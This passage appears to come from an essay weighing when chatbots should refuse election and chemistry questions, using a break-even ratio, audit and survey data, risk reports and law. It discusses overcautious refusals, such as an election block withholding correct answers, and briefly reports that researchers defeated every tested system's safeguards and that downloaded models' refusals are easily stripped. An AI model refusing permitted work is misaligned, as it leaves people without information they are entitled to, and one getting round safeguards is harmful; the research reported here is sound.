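Here *m* is the chance of a misleading answer, and *C* is the harm it does to the voter compared with getting no answer. *g* is the chance of a good answer, and *B* is how much more it helps the voter than the next source they would use. Rearranging the inequality shows that answering is worthwhile as long as the ratio of harm to benefit, *C*/*B*, is less than *g*/*m*.

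In the June 2026 test by de la Fuente and colleagues at ISD, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete and 12% were misleading. Leaving out the incomplete answers, that is about 5.9 good answers for every misleading one, so answering helps voters on balance unless a misleading answer does about six times as much harm as a good one does good. At the 30% error rate that researchers found for Copilot in 2023, and with all the other answers counted as good, that threshold is about 2.3 times.

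| Answers tested | Good | Misleading | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISD, English | 71% | 12% | 5.9 |
| ISD, Spanish | 55% | 18% | 3.1 |
| ISD, Ohio only | 52% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Copilot in 2023 | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |

The comparison is only illustrative, because the two tests covered different elections and questions and scored the answers differently. The result also depends heavily on the treatment of incomplete answers, which made up 16% of ISD's English responses. The English ratio would fall to about 2.5 if all of them misled voters and rise to about 7.3 if all of them were good enough.

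Whether a ratio of six is high or low depends on what voters do after a refusal. Someone who quickly finds the rule on an official website loses only a few minutes, while a wrong deadline could keep that person from voting, a loss far more than six times as large. For someone who gives up after a refusal, a good answer would matter about as much as a bad one, because either could determine whether that person votes.

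Suppose that every misleading answer loses a vote, and so does every refusal after which the voter fails to find the rule. With ISD's English figures, answering would save more votes than it lost if more than about one in seven refused voters would fail to find the rule. With Copilot's old error rate, that share would have to exceed 30%. The election audits tested chatbots, not voters, so they don't show what the share is.

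These figures probably overstate the danger of errors, because many wrong answers don't cause anyone to lose their vote. In ISD's test, chatbots often stated an old Minnesota rule that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a notary or a registered voter in the state. Since 2024, any adult US citizen can be the witness. A voter who followed the old rule would usually just have had a harder time finding one. Other errors could do more harm, such as when some chatbots suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

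A company can also reduce the harm from errors without refusing, by adding a link to the election office. Refusing is easier to justify when the facts change by the hour, as with live results, because a wrong answer is much more likely and a news site is a good substitute.

### Whether chatbots inform people as well as search does

The benefit of an answer, *B*, depends on how chatbots compare with the alternatives. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). In a survey just after Britain's July 2024 election, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to research politics and current affairs before the vote.

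The researchers then recruited 1,147 people for an experiment on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants rated true and false statements on a seven-point scale, researched two of the four issues, and rated the statements again. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model for their research, and the others used a search engine.

Researching an issue with either a chatbot or search made people believe true statements more and false ones less. The gap between their belief in true and false statements grew by about 0.26 points more on issues they researched than on issues they didn't. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval extends beyond the ±0.05 points that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. A large difference is therefore unlikely, but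 the experiment doesn't prove that chatbots and search were equally good.

Chatbot users finished faster, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8. For people who would otherwise search carefully, a chatbot's answer may do little more than save those two minutes. A refusal that sends them to a search engine does them little harm, as long as they do the search. But the participants had agreed to do research, and voters with a quick question may be less likely to keep looking.

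The experiment also concerned political issues, not registration deadlines. A slightly inaccurate summary of climate policy can still leave a reader better informed, but a slightly inaccurate deadline is useless. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that the study covered one country and a few models in short sessions. Newer models are more capable, so the result may well understate how useful they are.

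In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for one side or to agree with what the user already believed. Neither instruction made people's beliefs less accurate than a normal chatbot did. But a chatbot can change opinions without changing beliefs about facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a fixed message written by the same model. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. These results are a reason to restrict automated campaigning, as OpenAI does, but they offer little evidence about whether a chatbot should explain how to register to vote.

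### The case for caution

The best argument for refusing chemistry questions is that the worst outcomes are so bad. If *H* is large enough, a tiny risk can outweigh the inconvenience to a great many people. Anthropic makes this argument in its February risk report, saying that even a modest rise in the risk of a catastrophic attack should be a high priority. It adds that chemical and biological weapons are hard to defend against and that an attack may come with little warning.

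If the size of a possible harm were enough to justify a refusal, chatbots could refuse almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster that starts with a school chemistry lesson. There also has to be evidence that a particular kind of answer contributes to the harm. A general account of how a poison acts on the body usually helps an attacker much less than practical help with making or using it.

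Anthropic notes that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have so far been rare, with limited casualties. It considers chemical weapons less likely than biological ones to cause a catastrophe, because a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks and the authorities could notice the early ones. By this reasoning, a chemistry filter should be narrower than a biology filter, unless there is better evidence that AI makes chemical attacks easier.

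Another reason for caution is that a popular chatbot can repeat a mistake about an election rule to thousands of people, while an election official who misremembers the rule misleads a few callers. But refusals can reach just as many people. Google's block withheld correct answers as well as wrong ones from everyone who used Gemini's app. A company can also correct a repeated error for all users at once, if someone finds it in time.

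In most cases it makes sense to treat a dangerous answer as worse than a needless refusal, because nobody can undo a death or a missed vote, while a person who is refused can usually ask elsewhere. This reasoning fails when the user has no time to ask elsewhere, as when someone is breathing a toxic gas or asks where to vote shortly before the polls close.

The chemistry inequality also assumes that refusals work. By late 2025, UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, and such workarounds reduce the harm that refusals prevent. But safeguards can still delay misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

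### What other people lose

Much knowledge about dangerous chemicals protects people. Workers need to know which substances not to store together, and doctors need to recognize poisoning. Partial answers often cover these needs, but a filter that blocks the whole subject stops the question before the model can write one. The biology filter on Fable 5 at least passed the questions it blocked to another model.

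Some people also lose more than others when a chatbot refuses. A scientist at a large company can ask a colleague or apply for an exemption. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one major life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its weapons filters. A few hundred other people had exemptions, not counting users of its product for US officials with security clearances. People without these alternatives can have large losses that an average value of *v* doesn't show.

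The same problem arises with voting. A company that applied the break-even rule mechanically would refuse questions in Spanish before it refused them in English, because its Spanish answers were worse. Some Spanish-speaking voters may also have fewer good sources to turn to, so a refusal could hurt them more. One could reply that wrong answers hurt these voters too, and that a company shouldn't give them bad information for the sake of equality. De la Fuente and colleagues instead urge developers to make their Spanish answers as complete as their English ones. They believe the models mostly have the knowledge but leave it out.

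Chatbots could also improve their referrals in Spanish. When ISD's researchers gave the models misleading claims, 81% of the English responses referred users to official sources, compared with 69% of the Spanish responses.

Refusals may also make people trust a chatbot less. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user may switch to one with weaker safeguards, and the first developer would lose the chance to add a warning. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Wrong answers can damage trust too, but too much trust is also dangerous, because users may not check what a chatbot tells them, such as a deadline. In the survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them accurate.

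### What the law requires

The law sets some limits but leaves most of these choices to companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and from helping anyone do so. Each state must also prohibit these activities in its own criminal law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons largely by purpose. A toxic chemical is not a weapon if people hold it for industry, medicine, research or protection, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. The treaty also supports the exchange of scientific information for peaceful uses. It therefore gives a developer good reason to refuse to help make a weapon, but no reason to refuse questions about toxicology.

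Purpose also matters under US federal law. It is a crime to teach someone to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, including a chemical one, with the intent that the teaching be used in a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to teach this to a particular person while knowing that they plan such a crime. A company that answers general questions from strangers normally has no such intent and doesn't know of any such plan. A user who announces a violent plan is a harder case, because it is unclear whether a company "knows" what someone has typed to its model.

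Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". Governments may restrict it only by law and only where necessary, for example to protect national security, public health or the rights of others. A ban on giving out instructions for chemical weapons could meet that test, but it would be very hard to justify banning chatbots from telling voters who the candidates are.

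The covenant binds governments, so a company that refuses to answer a question doesn't violate it. Nobody has a general legal right to an answer from ChatGPT. Article 19 is more relevant when a government makes companies refuse, as China does with political subjects.

Governments can also encourage refusals without ordering them. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) warns that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act may lead companies to restrict lawful political content, because they can be penalized for failing to reduce "systemic risk". A company could be fined for answering too much, but refusing too much mostly annoys its users. This incentive to refuse is plausible, but refusals still fell in the think tank's own tests.

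### Common rules or variety

Uplift depends on what other sources, including other chatbots, offer. If nine developers refuse a dangerous request and a tenth answers it, the nine refusals still inconvenience honest users but prevent little harm. This is the main argument for common rules on weapons. It also lets each developer excuse a lenient policy by pointing to the others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its model's biological risk with that of models anyone can download, and calls the difference "immaterial".

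In its February report, Anthropic addressed this problem by considering both the risk its models add to that posed by other companies' systems and the total risk if every developer had similar models and safeguards. It judged both to be very low but not negligible. The total risk is the better test for a common rule, because it doesn't let each company assume the others will stay lenient.

Even a rule that all major companies followed would have gaps, because people can cheaply remove the trained refusals from a model they have downloaded. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that downloadable models were only four to eight months behind the leading ones. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems are still worthwhile because they create an "adaptation buffer", time for governments and others to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available.

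Developers could also share testing methods without adopting the same refusals. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would require all leading developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results. This would help because companies now measure uplift in ways that are hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no developer's model report met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

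Common rules are much less attractive for politics. If every company had copied Google's election block in 2024, voters could not have turned to ChatGPT instead. A shared list of forbidden political subjects would also let governments press for changes to one list instead of pressuring each company separately. Nor do common rules guarantee that models will behave alike. China already imposes rules of this kind, and models there still differ widely in how often they refuse.

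Variety among chatbots is less useful against factual errors. When several models give the same outdated rule, as most did for Arizona's signature deadline, someone who checks one chatbot against another will probably become more confident in a wrong answer. To prevent these errors, companies need to share current data from election offices. Variety is also no help to people who don't know that another chatbot might answer, can't use it or don't have time to try.
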